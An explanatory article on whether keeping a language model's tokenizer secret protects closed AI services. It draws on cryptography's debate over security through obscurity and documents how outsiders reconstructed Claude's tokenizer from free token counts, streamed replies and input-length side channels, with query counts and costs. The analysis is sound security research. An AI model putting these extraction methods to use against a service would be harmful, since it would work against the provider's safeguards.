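# How much publishing a tokenizer helps attackers against closed AI models

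## What a tokenizer is and which companies publish theirs

A tokenizer is the program that turns text into tokens for a language model and turns the model's output tokens back into text. A token is a piece of text that the model treats as one unit, such as a word, part of a word or a single byte. Developers choose a tokenizer before they train a model, and the model learns to work only with that tokenizer. AI companies charge by the token and set the maximum length of a conversation in tokens.

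Companies that keep their models private differ over whether to publish the tokenizer. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has long released its tokenizers as free software. Google shows customers how its Gemini models divide any text they submit into tokens. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports only how many tokens a text contains. A tokenizer contains none of the numbers that a model learns in training, so publishing it does not let anyone run or copy the model. But it determines the exact sequence of tokens the model receives for a given text, and some attacks work at the level of tokens. The security value of withholding a tokenizer depends on how many attacks need it and how easily an outsider can work it out by using the service.

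A closed model is one that a company offers as a service without releasing its weights, the numbers learned in training. Customers' programs send text to the model and receive its output through an API (application programming interface). Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which are the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens. A side channel is information that a system gives away through its normal operation rather than through its intended output. For example, the timing of a reply can give clues about what the system is doing.

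### How text becomes tokens

A language model computes with numbers, so the tokenizer assigns every token an integer, its token ID. The model uses the ID to look up a row in a table of learned values, and that row is the only information it receives about the token's text. A tokenizer's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can produce.

Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* that choosing a vocabulary size means trading a large vocabulary against long sequences of tokens. Their simplest tokenizer has a vocabulary of the 65 characters needed for a file of Shakespeare, and it turns 1,000 characters into 1,000 tokens. Other scripts and emoji need far more characters. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, covered 149,813 of them in its September 2023 version and is still growing. Developers can avoid such a large and changing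 vocabulary by using bytes instead, because the common encoding UTF-8 writes any character as one to four bytes and there are only 256 different bytes. But a vocabulary of bytes makes sequences very long, and a model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, which was 1,024 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

Byte-pair encoding, the method behind OpenAI's tokenizers and many others, starts with bytes and adds longer tokens for frequent sequences. The developer runs it once over a large sample of text. The program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. In one English paragraph of about 500 characters, Karpathy and Turgutlu found that the most common pair was the letter e followed by a space, which occurred 20 times. They also work through the string "aaabdaaabac".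 The first round joins "aa", the second joins "ab", and the third joins those two new tokens into "aaab". The three rounds shorten the string from eleven tokens to five and enlarge the vocabulary from four to seven.

The ordered record of these joins is the merge list, and the tokenizer applies it to every new text. Take the word "then" and a toy merge list of three rules:

1. t + h → th
2. h + e → he
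3. e + n → en

The tokenizer starts with the four letters as separate tokens. Rule 1 joins the first two, which leaves th, e and n. Rule 2 has no effect because no h now stands alone. Rule 3 joins e and n, so the word ends as two tokens, th and en. If h + e had been the most common pair in the developer's sample, it would have come first in the list. The tokenizer would then have joined h and e first, neither of the other rules could have applied, and the word would have ended as three tokens, t, he and n. Both tokenizers have the same seven tokens in their vocabulary, but the different merge order changes where the word splits and how many tokens the customer pays for.

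Real merge lists are much longer. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of the 256 bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and one special token. A token covers about four bytes of text on average, according to *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), the description of OpenAI's tokenizer library. Common word endings tend to become separate tokens, so "encoding" often splits into "encod" and "ing". Jain thinks this helps the model generalise, because the same "ing" appears in many contexts. Other splits look arbitrary. For example, the GPT-2 tokenizer turns 127 into one token and 677 into two. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), the phrase "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens, starting with "t", "ik" and "token". Spaces usually belong to the word that follows them.

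Some tokenizers normalise text before they apply any merges, which means they rewrite different codings of the same text into one form. The letter é, for instance, can be a single Unicode character or a plain e followed by a separate accent, and a tokenizer that normalises may treat the two alike. Jain describes byte-pair encoding as reversible and lossless, but a tokenizer loses this property if its normalisation discards such differences. OpenAI's tokenizers use a split pattern, a rule that cuts the text into chunks such as words, runs of digits and punctuation marks. Merges take place only inside a chunk, so an outsider with the right merge list but the wrong split pattern would still tokenize some texts incorrectly.

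Special tokens are reserved tokens that mark structure, and they do not come from the merge list. GPT-2's single special token marks the end of a document. Chat models need others to show who is speaking. *gm.text.Tokenizer*, part of the documentation for Google's Gemma family of open models, lists a token for the start of a conversation turn and a range of unused tokens that developers can redefine. Special tokens matter for security because the model treats them as instructions about structure, not as something the user wrote. Karpathy and Turgutlu mention that confusion between the two can make a model halt abruptly when the characters of the end-of-document marker appear in its input.

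The message template is the fixed pattern of special tokens, and sometimes other text, that a service places around what the user typed, which adds to the token count. In the PyPI package *ctok*, an unofficial reconstruction of Claude's token counts, the text "hello, world" takes three tokens under an older version of the tokenizer, and the template adds seven.

### The parts that a company can disclose separately

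A company can publish some of these parts and keep others back. In tiktoken, OpenAI calls one complete set of tokenizer data an encoding. Each encoding has a name, such as cl100k_base, and contains a split pattern, a table of merge ranks and a set of special tokens. The table lists each token with its place in the merge order, so OpenAI discloses both the vocabulary and the merge order. Another company might publish its vocabulary as an unordered list. In the toy example, an outsider with such a list would know that th, he and en are tokens but could not tell whether "then" splits into two tokens or three.

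Special tokens are easy to separate from the rest of a tokenizer because the merges work without them. Jain shows developers how to add two markers, for the start and end of a message, to a published OpenAI encoding that lacks them. Someone who has the vocabulary and merge list but not the special tokens and the template can split ordinary text correctly but cannot reproduce the full sequence that reaches the model.

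Reporting exact token counts discloses less than publishing the tokenizer. A company can report that a text contains 14 tokens without revealing where one token ends and the next begins. But each count still reveals a little about the merge list. In the toy example, a count of two for "then" rules out the list that starts with h + e.

Running a tokenizer doesn't require the text it was trained on, and encodings in tiktoken don't include that text. But training merges the most frequent pairs first, so the order of the merge list roughly ranks what was common in the text. Publishing the list therefore reveals something about the data even if the company never describes it.

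### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish

The table compares the three companies' practice for their closed models as of late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and merge order | Published up to the GPT-5 series; unconfirmed for GPT-6 | Published through the open Gemma models | Unpublished for Claude 3 and later |
| Special tokens | Partly published | Published for Gemma | Unpublished |
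| Token IDs for a given text | Customers can compute them offline | Available from the API or offline | Unavailable |
| Token counts | Offline, and in the API's usage figures | From the API or offline | From a free counting service, as an estimate |

OpenAI's library returns a model's encoding when a developer enters the model's name. The changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* lists support for GPT-5 from version 0.11.0. Gitpedia's *tiktoken rs*, which describes an independent version of the library, matches the GPT-5 series to o200k_base, the encoding also used by GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4 models. OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, use a related encoding, o200k_harmony, which has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens according to the cloud company Modal. OpenAI says it gives developers a way to count tokens so that they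 can tell whether a text is too long for a model and how much a request will cost.

It is less clear which encoding GPT-6 uses. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists token prices but doesn't name an encoding, and Jain's description of the August 2026 tiktoken release doesn't mention GPT-6. OpenAI may well have kept o200k_base, which it had already used for several generations of models. But that history is weak evidence, because OpenAI has changed encodings before, including between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

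Google discloses token boundaries through an API call that, according to Google Cloud's *List and count tokens*, returns the ID and text of every token in a prompt. Google recommends the call for troubleshooting and for analysing how a model behaves. In Google's example, the call returns eleven tokens for the question "What's the longest word in the English language?" According to a guide by Mintlify, the call works only on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI. Google's software kit for Gemini developers can also split text on the customer's computer without contacting Google, and according to Mintlify it gives the same counts as the API.

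The offline version is possible because Gemini shares a tokenizer with Gemma, whose files anyone can download. Docs.rs' *Crate gemini_tokenizer*, the documentation for a third-party version of Google's kit, lists the Gemma 3 tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, for Gemini models from 2.0 to the preview of Gemini 3 Pro. A one-line reply to the question *I’m curious, will Google release Gemini’s Vocabulary of it’s Tokenizer?* on Google's developer forum directed the user to Gemma.

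Gemini 4 very probably continues this arrangement. The software kit's release notes, in NewReleases' *github googleapis/python-genai v2.9.0-rc1* (2026), list Gemini 4 among the models that the offline tokenizer already covered in June 2026. According to Google's *Class LocalTokenizer*, such coverage of future Gemini versions depends on open-source tokenizer models. Neither source identifies which Gemma generation's tokenizer Gemini 4 uses. Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card for the newer open family, gives a vocabulary of about 262,000, which matches Gemma 3's, but two vocabularies of equal size need not be identical. Identical splits would not be enough to identify the tokenizer either. Google Cloud's documentation has two sample outputs for the question about the longest word, one from the API and one from the offline tokenizer, with the same eleven pieces of text but different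 IDs, probably because one sample predates a change of tokenizer.

Meta and Mistral distribute tokenizers with their open-weight models. *tiktoken 3.3.0*, the Docs.rs documentation for another independent library, covers tokenizers from both companies and from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone who runs an open-weight model needs its tokenizer, so these releases are poor evidence of whether the same companies would publish a closed model's tokenizer.

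Anthropic has been the most restrictive of the three. Rando and Tramèr, in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, observed in 2024 that the company had launched Claude 3 without releasing its tokenizer. Claude still does not expose token boundaries, according to the description of ctok on PyPI. Anthropic instead offers a counting endpoint, an API address that accepts a message and returns the number of tokens in it. Anthropic's *Token counting* recommends the endpoint for managing costs and rate limits, choosing between models and fitting prompts to a target length. According to Anthropic's *Count tokens in a Message*, the endpoint counts tools, images and documents as well as text, without a model having to write a reply.

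An earlier edition of the documentation, from the period of Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives more detail. Counting was free, and Anthropic limited customers to between 100 and 8,000 requests a minute, depending on their usage tier. These requests did not count towards the limits on ordinary messages. In the sample results, "Hello, Claude" with a four-word instruction came to 14 tokens, and a short question about the weather came to 403 with the definition of a forecast tool included. Anthropic advised customers to treat the count as an estimate, which could differ slightly from the number in the actual message and might include tokens that Anthropic adds automatically and does not bill for. The estimate is close enough for budgeting, and customers can request it for any current model. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) used the endpoint to compare Claude Opus 4.7,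 for which Anthropic changed its tokenizer in April 2026, with the model before it.

Anthropic does not explain in the endpoint's documentation why it withholds the tokenizer, and a search found no other public explanation. The motive could be protection against attacks or ordinary commercial secrecy, so the policy is not evidence that Anthropic's own security staff consider the tokenizer sensitive.

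## How to measure what secrecy costs an attacker

Withholding a tokenizer makes an attack more expensive only if the attacker would have used the tokenizer. Such an attacker has two options: get hold of a reconstruction, which is an unofficial copy of the tokenizer or of its token counts, or carry on without one. The cheaper option depends on three quantities:

- R, the recovery cost, is the one-off cost of building a reconstruction.
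- n is the number of attackers who share that reconstruction.
- v is what knowing the tokenizer saves one attacker.

If the attackers split the recovery cost equally, each pays R/n. An attacker who does without the tokenizer loses the saving, v. Since attackers can choose the cheaper option, secrecy adds at most the smaller of the two to each attacker's costs:

added cost per attacker ≤ min(R/n, v)

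In an example with invented numbers, an attack costs $20,000 when the tokenizer is public and $2,000 more when it is secret, and reconstructing the tokenizer costs $10,000. A lone attacker would not spend $10,000 to save $2,000, so they would attack without the tokenizer for $22,000, and secrecy would add 10% to the cost. If 50 attackers split the cost of one reconstruction, each would pay $200 for it, and secrecy would add only 1%.

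| Attackers sharing (n) | Share of R for each | Cheaper option | Added cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | Do without | $2,000 | 10% |
| 5 | $2,000 | Either | $2,000 | 10% |
| 10 | $1,000 | Share a reconstruction | $1,000 | 5% |
| 50 | $200 | Share a reconstruction | $200 | 1% |

A high recovery cost can therefore make protection look stronger than it is. If R rose from $10,000 to $1 million, the lone attacker would still lose only $2,000. The increase would matter only to groups, which would need 500 attackers instead of five to share a reconstruction before it paid for itself.

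Many attacks don't use the tokenizer, so v is zero and secrecy adds nothing, however large R is. Other attacks might fail completely without it. For those, v is the extra cost of the next-best way to reach the same goal or, if there is none, the whole profit the attacker expected.

The formula gives an upper limit because attackers may have cheaper options than these two. A partial reconstruction could provide most of the saving at a fraction of the cost. Somebody may also have published a reconstruction built for another purpose, such as predicting bills. The ctok package for Claude's token counts is already public, so an attacker who finds it accurate enough pays almost nothing, even when working alone.

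An added cost stops an attack only if it makes the attack unprofitable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to General Server Security* (2008) uses the term "work factor" for the principle that breaking a system should take more work than the attacker stands to gain. In the invented example, secrecy deters a lone attacker who expects to gain between $20,000 and $22,000. An attacker who expects less would not have attacked anyway, and one who expects more still will. With 50 attackers sharing, the range shrinks to between $20,000 and $20,200.

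### Delay, detection and skill

Reconstructing a tokenizer takes an attacker time as well as money, and that delay could help a company that spends the first weeks after a release finding and fixing weaknesses.

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that military ciphers need to hold for longer than the three or four hours some authorities of the time thought sufficient. They reasoned that orders in wartime soon lose their importance, but Kerckhoffs pointed out that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has worked out one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. Keeping a tokenizer secret likewise delays only the first attacker, who has to wait for a reconstruction that later attackers can use at once.

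Defenders can also overestimate how long secrecy will delay an attacker. Kerckhoffs tells of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister didn't have the key, so he asked a staff officer to decipher the dispatch without it. The officer succeeded within hours.

An attacker who builds a reconstruction through an API also risks being noticed, since the requests come from an account and the company can log them. The company might close the account or start watching for the attack itself. But customers have good reasons to count tokens, so heavy counting is weak evidence of bad intent. There seem to be no public figures on how often AI companies notice such probing. Only whoever builds the reconstruction takes this risk, because people who download it later don't need to probe the API.

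Lack of skill may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, interviewed network security experts and concluded that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who followed someone else's instructions and were stuck if a step failed. A secret tokenizer could stop them even if recovering it is inexpensive, because they could not do the work themselves. This protection would last only until a skilled person packaged a reconstruction for others to use.

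### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long advised against relying on secrets of this kind. Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third was that its users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant keeping the material part of the system secret, such as tables, dictionaries and machines, and he explicitly excluded the key. If too many people held these materials, any engagement could compromise the whole system.

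*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that security should depend only on the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. It also draws a more general rule from Kerckhoffs' second and third requirements. Any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have as few secrets as possible and they should be easy to replace.

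In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system. He admitted that this is often untrue, but defended the assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe" and as realistic in the long run, because designers must expect the enemy to discover the system.

Shannon also worked out how quickly observations narrow down a secret. A simple substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, but about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to leave essentially one solution. Token counts similarly narrow down the possible merge lists, so the huge number of possible tokenizers is a poor measure of how safe one is. Shannon treated the work needed to find the solution, which is what R measures, as a separate question, because two ciphers can be solved from the same small amount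 of intercepted text but take very different amounts of work.

Computer security has a similar rule called open design. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) quotes the version by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who wanted protection to depend on keys or passwords so that many reviewers could examine the mechanism without weakening it. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. A closed model's tokenizer is a borderline case of wide distribution, because the company keeps the file private but lets every customer use the tokenizer. NIST's server guide, still listed as final, also includes open design among its principles, under which security "should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components".

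Under these rules, designers should not depend on a design staying secret, but they do not have to publish it. A company can therefore withhold its tokenizer and still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as its safeguards would work if the tokenizer became public.

### Why a tokenizer is harder to replace than a key

*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than algorithms. First, people can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks, while an algorithm is hard to vary. Second, if keys are random, the defender can calculate how much effort it takes to guess one, but nobody can predict how long an adversary will need to guess an algorithm.

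A tokenizer has both of these weaknesses. Every customer of a model normally uses the same one, so a single reconstruction works against the whole service. Its merges also follow frequency rather than chance, so outsiders can predict that common English words will probably be tokens. The company can't calculate R from vocabulary size and learns its true value only when somebody attempts a reconstruction.

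The largest difference between a secret tokenizer and a password or API key is how hard it is to replace. A company can cancel a leaked password or key within minutes and issue another. If it changes the tokenizer, the same token ID may stand for different text, so the model's table of learned values no longer matches its input. The company has to train a new model, or adapt the old one by learning new values for the changed tokens and training it further until it works well with text split in the new way. It then has to test the model again, and customers' existing prompts have different token counts and prices.

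Companies sometimes change tokenizers between models, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.7. Each change makes the existing reconstruction out of date, so somebody has to reconstruct the tokenizer again, and n includes only the attackers who use a reconstruction before the next change. But the second reconstruction probably takes less work than the first, because its builders already have a method.

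### When secrecy helps

The best-known attempt to reconcile the two sides of this argument is Swire's 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. Swire's answer is that both can be right in different conditions. The model depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

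| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military |

The smaller min(R/n, v) is, the less publishing a tokenizer helps attackers, so this value indicates the tokenizer's column. The row, which reflects how much publication helps defenders, is harder to settle. Swire thought disclosure helps defenders most when there are many outside users and no way to inform only the friendly ones or make sure they install a fix. Thousands of organisations have to install each fix to ordinary packaged software, whereas the company behind a closed model can change its safeguards centrally without telling anyone how the tokenizer works. This is a real argument for secrecy, although developers who build products on the model also have to defend those products and can't inspect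 the tokenizer.

In the 2001 draft, Swire illustrates the attackers' side with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but the next one knows to walk around it. Hiding a defence works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it and cannot tell others. It works badly for firewalls, packaged software and encryption, which attackers can probe easily and repeatedly. A tokenizer behind an API is much more like these than like the pit, because customers can query it thousands of times, learn something from each answer and publish the result. In the formula, easy probing lowers R and publication raises n.

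Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because an intruder can pass a hidden camera without learning it is there. By this test, an AI company has more reason to hide its methods for spotting suspicious accounts than its tokenizer.

Using the model still requires an estimate of how much attackers learn, and defenders may get it wrong. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) gives the example of a defender who assumes that "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed in a comment that this is often hard to estimate. He also accepted that if attackers need only sufficient information, not the best possible, there is less reason to withhold it. For tokenizers, the relevant R is likewise the cost of a reconstruction good enough for the attack.

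Hiding the design helped protect Germany's Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War. Swire notes that the Allies could make progress on its daily keys only after spies had learned enough about how the system worked. Knowing the design helped them a great deal, so v was large. Swire therefore allows that people who want more security than a public cipher offers might prefer to hide both the cipher and the key.

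The same reasoning supports defence in depth, which puts several barriers between an attacker and the goal. According to NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), protection should not rely on a single element, and successive barriers should differ in kind. Supporters of secrecy can argue that a withheld tokenizer is one more barrier, and that raising an attacker's costs by even 1% is worthwhile if it costs the company nothing. This argument is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, provided the other barriers hold when the tokenizer leaks. If a safeguard would fail once attackers knew the tokenizer, the company is relying on a secret it cannot quickly replace.

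NIST also recommends varying a system's design because unpredictability makes attacks harder to plan, but adds that the drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. Swire similarly suggests replacing old hidden defenses with new ones so that attackers' knowledge goes out of date. Frequent changes are practical for passwords and for the rules that flag suspicious accounts, but changing a tokenizer often enough to have the same effect would mean repeatedly retraining or adapting the model.

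## Recovering a tokenizer from token counts and streamed text

Since 2023, outsiders have published several results on recovering a tokenizer through ordinary access to a model. These results quantify the effort required, R, which fell from hundreds of millions of queries in the first experiment to a few hundred thousand free requests in 2026.

### The limit on input length

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies leaks from the parts of an AI system that surround the model, such as filters and tokenizers. Some systems cut off text beyond the model's input limit. The model then answers without the missing text, so its answers reveal whether an input was longer than the limit.

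They tested this signal on GPT-2, whose tokenizer is public, and recovered the entire vocabulary. This took 819,869,857 queries, or about 16,000 for each of the 50,257 tokens, partly because each query reveals only whether the text fits. Each query also has to approach GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, so the whole experiment would use roughly 840 billion tokens. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $840,000. The same experiment would cost proportionally more on many newer models, which accept inputs hundreds of times longer.

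An attacker who only wants to know how the tokenizer splits a particular text would need far fewer queries. Debenedetti and colleagues needed about 30,000 queries per megabyte of Wikipedia text, or about one query for every eight tokens, assuming four bytes per token. Longer texts needed fewer queries per byte, probably because common words recur. The researchers suggested that someone could use this method to look up how a model splits a string while designing an adversarial example, an input meant to make the model fail, or to check whether one company's model uses another company's tokenizer.

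The experiment shows that a vocabulary can leak through the input limit, but not how much it would cost to recover a secret one. Debenedetti and colleagues mentioned that Claude's tokenizer is secret but reported no test on Claude. For their attacks, they generally assumed that the attacker knows how the system's components work, partly because they thought the secrecy of such details was "likely short-lived".

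### Streamed text

Chat services usually stream replies, sending the text in pieces while the model is still writing. Anthropic had published the tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2 but not the different one used in Claude 3. Soon after Claude 3's release in 2024, Rando and Tramèr found that the model's replies arrived one token at a time. Anyone who looked at the network traffic could therefore see where each token ended, which token counts don't show directly.

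Rando and Tramèr checked that the pieces were tokens and not simply words. When they limited a reply to one or two tokens, the text they received matched one or two pieces. The token count the API reported was also always three more than the number of pieces. They thought the extra three might include tokens that mark the start and end of the text.

This method costs almost nothing to set up but is expensive to use, because the model has to write out every text to be split into tokens and the customer pays for the output. Rando and Tramèr called it "probably the least efficient implementation of a tokenizer". They invited users to send in the tokens they found to help build a shared vocabulary.

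Rando and Tramèr believed that their tool very likely approximated the tokenizer closely, but wrote that it was unclear how faithful it would be. One reason for doubt is that a model can write a word as a different series of tokens than the tokenizer produces when a user types it. How the tokenizer splits the input usually matters more to an attacker.

It is also unclear whether Claude still streams single tokens, since there seems to be no public test of the newer models. According to ctok's PyPI page, Claude does not expose token boundaries. This suggests that they can no longer be read from the stream, but it may only mean that Anthropic offers no official way to see them.

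In forum comments about Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Kopel posted apparent token boundaries for Ancient Greek phrases, along with a number of "hidden" tokens that had no visible text. Kopel asked whether Opus 4.7 had done well on a Greek exercise because its tokenizer handled accents more cleanly. That is unlikely, because both versions split the accented words into nearly the same small pieces. The comments show that outsiders were still publishing token boundaries for Claude in 2026, but they aren't evidence that streaming still reveals those boundaries, because Kopel doesn't state the method.

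### Free token counts

A token count carries more information than a yes or no. In 2024 the researcher Sander Land identified about 22,000 of Claude's tokens, first from billing data and later from Anthropic's counting endpoint, according to *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter*. Anthropic had released the endpoint free of charge a few days before Willison wrote *Claude Token Counter* (2024) at the start of November.

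*Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator* is the technical report for ctoc, a program from February 2026 that estimates Claude's token counts without contacting Anthropic. Its developers designed it for coding agents, which need to track how much text still fits into the model's input and would otherwise have to call the API for every file.

The ctoc developers checked 276,640 possible tokens against the endpoint and confirmed 36,495. The calls were free but required an account with a positive balance. At the reported rate of five to seven checks per second, this would take 11 to 15 hours of continuous requests. The developers needed fewer than eight checks per confirmed token, compared with about 16,000 queries per token in the GPT-2 experiment. The two figures are not fully comparable, because ctoc's vocabulary is incomplete and the last tokens are the hardest to find.

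The cost was also low because the developers could make good guesses. About 93% of the tokens they confirmed came from tokenizers that other companies and researchers had already published, mostly from OpenAI's encoding for GPT-4. Model developers train their tokenizers on similar text, so the vocabularies overlap heavily. The cost of recovering Claude's tokenizer therefore depends partly on what Anthropic's competitors disclose, which Anthropic can't control.

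The developers compared ctoc's estimates with Anthropic's counts for three small collections of text. Anthropic's count was 96.1% of the estimate for nine files of ctoc's own Python code, 95.1% for nine files of code and documentation from another project, and 99.2% for five samples of English prose. ctoc therefore overestimated by about 1% to 5%. These are totals for whole collections, so they don't show how often ctoc counts an individual sentence exactly right.

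The endpoint processed some texts before counting them, in ways that Anthropic had not documented. This misled the developers about 2,000 possible tokens. For example, they wrongly rejected 1,006 tokens that start with a digit and had to restore them later. Such quirks add to the work of recovering a tokenizer, but only until somebody describes them publicly, as the ctoc developers did.

ctoc is weakest on languages other than English and on words in capital letters. Only 3,156 of its tokens contain characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and symbols. Anthropic counts the word STRATEGY as two tokens, but ctoc breaks it into single letters. The developers attribute this to word fragments they had not found.

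Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) suggests a different explanation. The paper examines how a small research model completes an acronym with the letters DAG. The model's tokenizer has a special "Caps Lock" token, so the model produces the lower-case token "dag". If Claude's tokenizer works the same way, STRATEGY is two tokens, Caps Lock and the ordinary token for "strategy".

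Ameisen and colleagues describe the Caps Lock token for the 18-layer research model, not for a commercial version of Claude. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, and online readers have reported that its diagrams show a similar marker for words with an initial capital. Anthropic published both papers in March 2025, almost a year before ctoc appeared, so an unusual feature of the tokenizer's design was probably already public, even though the tokenizer was not.

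Other developers soon built on ctoc. *ah-ah-ah v0.1.0*, which describes a software library for counting tokens, includes a vocabulary from an extended copy of ctoc. The maintainer of that copy had tested about 485,000 possible tokens and confirmed 38,360. That was 75% more checks than in the original project for only 5% more tokens, so the original search had already found most of the tokens this approach could find.

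### The new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic used the same tokenizer for about two years, from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 introduced a new one, which made the existing reconstructions out of date, but the token-counting endpoint accepted both old and new models, so anyone could compare the two tokenizers, as Willison did.

The blog post *opus 4.7* (17 April 2026) did this for 53 languages and 12 types of data. English prose took 31% more tokens than before and source code 22% more. The largest increase, 51%, was for names in code that join several words, such as getUserByEmail. Counts for Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and several other languages did not change. The post concluded that Anthropic had removed long English tokens from the vocabulary. Free token counts had produced a rough description of the new tokenizer almost immediately, though not a copy of it.

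A full reconstruction took longer. In an online discussion of Willison's comparison a few days after the release, one commenter was surprised that nobody had reverse-engineered the tokenizer yet, since the free counting services seemed to make it easy. The ctok page mentions a change to its test data on 12 August 2026, so the project was running by then. The reconstruction probably appeared between a few days and four months after the release, but the public record doesn't give a firm date.

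The ctok files are in Land's GitHub account, so the project seems to continue the work on Claude's tokenizer that Land began in 2024. Version 1.4.0, from November 2026, covers both the old and new tokenizers. The table shows how many texts had a ctok count that exactly matched Anthropic's.

| Test texts | Used to build ctok? | Old tokenizer | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish collection, 350 languages | Yes | 962,053 of 962,054 | 962,054 of 962,054 |
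| Rosetta Code, main sample | Yes | 1,741 of 1,741 | 1,741 of 1,741 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 501 languages | Yes, since August 2026 | 501 of 501 | 501 of 501 |
| MultiPL-E, 22 programming languages | No | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Rosetta Code, separate sample | No | 250 of 250 | 250 of 250 |

The first three rows are weaker evidence than the last two, because the developers used the texts in those three rows to decide which pieces belong in the vocabulary. In the last two rows, ctok got all 272 held-out texts right. If those texts were a random sample, a tokenizer with a true error rate above about 1.1% would have less than a 5% chance of getting them all right. But both held-out collections consist of programming material, so the results are less informative about ordinary prose, especially in languages with little text online.

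When ctok makes an error, it seems to predict too many tokens. It never predicted too few in more than two million stored measurements for each tokenizer. Overcounts can't cancel each other out within a text, so an exact match on a long document is good evidence that ctok counted every part of it correctly. The developers warn that this does not guarantee the same result for any new text.

They don't report what the reconstruction cost. There are 2,276,929 stored measurements for the old tokenizer and 2,328,425 for the new one, roughly eight times as many as ctoc's checks in each case. Under the limits in the earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation, one customer could make that many requests for free in between about five hours and 16 days, depending on the usage tier. Most of R was therefore probably the labour of someone who already knew the subject well. Neither ctoc's nor ctok's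 documentation mentions a warning or a blocked account.

One reconstruction can also work for several models. According to the ctok page, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 share Opus 4.7's vocabulary but differ from it in the message template. Small changes still cause errors until ctok is updated. The token count for Opus 5.5 is two higher than for Opus 5, and ctok 1.4.0 did not yet account for this. But correcting a constant two-token difference is much less work than recovering a new vocabulary.

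### What the reconstructions lack

A reconstruction can match every token count and still have the wrong token boundaries. If the vocabulary in the earlier toy example also contained "hen", the word "then" could be split into "th" and "en" or into "t" and "hen", and both splits have two tokens. When several splits are equally short, ctok chooses the one with the longest first token. Its developers describe the result as one valid split and do not claim it is Anthropic's. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how often it is wrong, because there are no official boundaries to compare it with.

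The ctoc developers argue that additional counts can reveal token boundaries in individual texts, and they suggest streamed text as a further check. So boundaries take more work to recover than counts, but they may still be recoverable. An attacker who cares about only a few short strings would need only the boundaries in those strings.

The two projects describe Claude's tokens differently. In ctoc, a space usually belongs to the word that follows it, and half of the tokens in the vocabulary start with a space. In ctok, invisible markers show where words begin and end and which letters are capitals, and the old tokenizer has 48,813 pieces. Both descriptions predict token counts fairly well, so accurate counts are weak evidence about a tokenizer's structure. The ctok description is more likely to be close to the truth, because it predicts counts better and its markers for capital letters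 resemble Anthropic's Caps Lock token. Its vocabulary for Opus 4.7 has only 15,283 pieces, which supports the blogger's guess that Anthropic had shrunk the vocabulary.

Neither project recovered a merge list. To split a text, ctoc takes the longest token that fits at each point, while ctok looks for the split with the fewest tokens. A merge list doesn't always produce the fewest tokens. In the toy example, the list that starts with h + e splits "then" into three tokens even though the vocabulary allows two. If Claude's tokenizer used an ordinary merge list, ctok should sometimes predict too few tokens, but it never did in 4.6 million stored measurements. Claude's tokenizer may therefore split text in some other way and have no ordinary merge list to recover. This evidence is only suggestive, since the developers selected the vocabulary partly to fit the same measurements.

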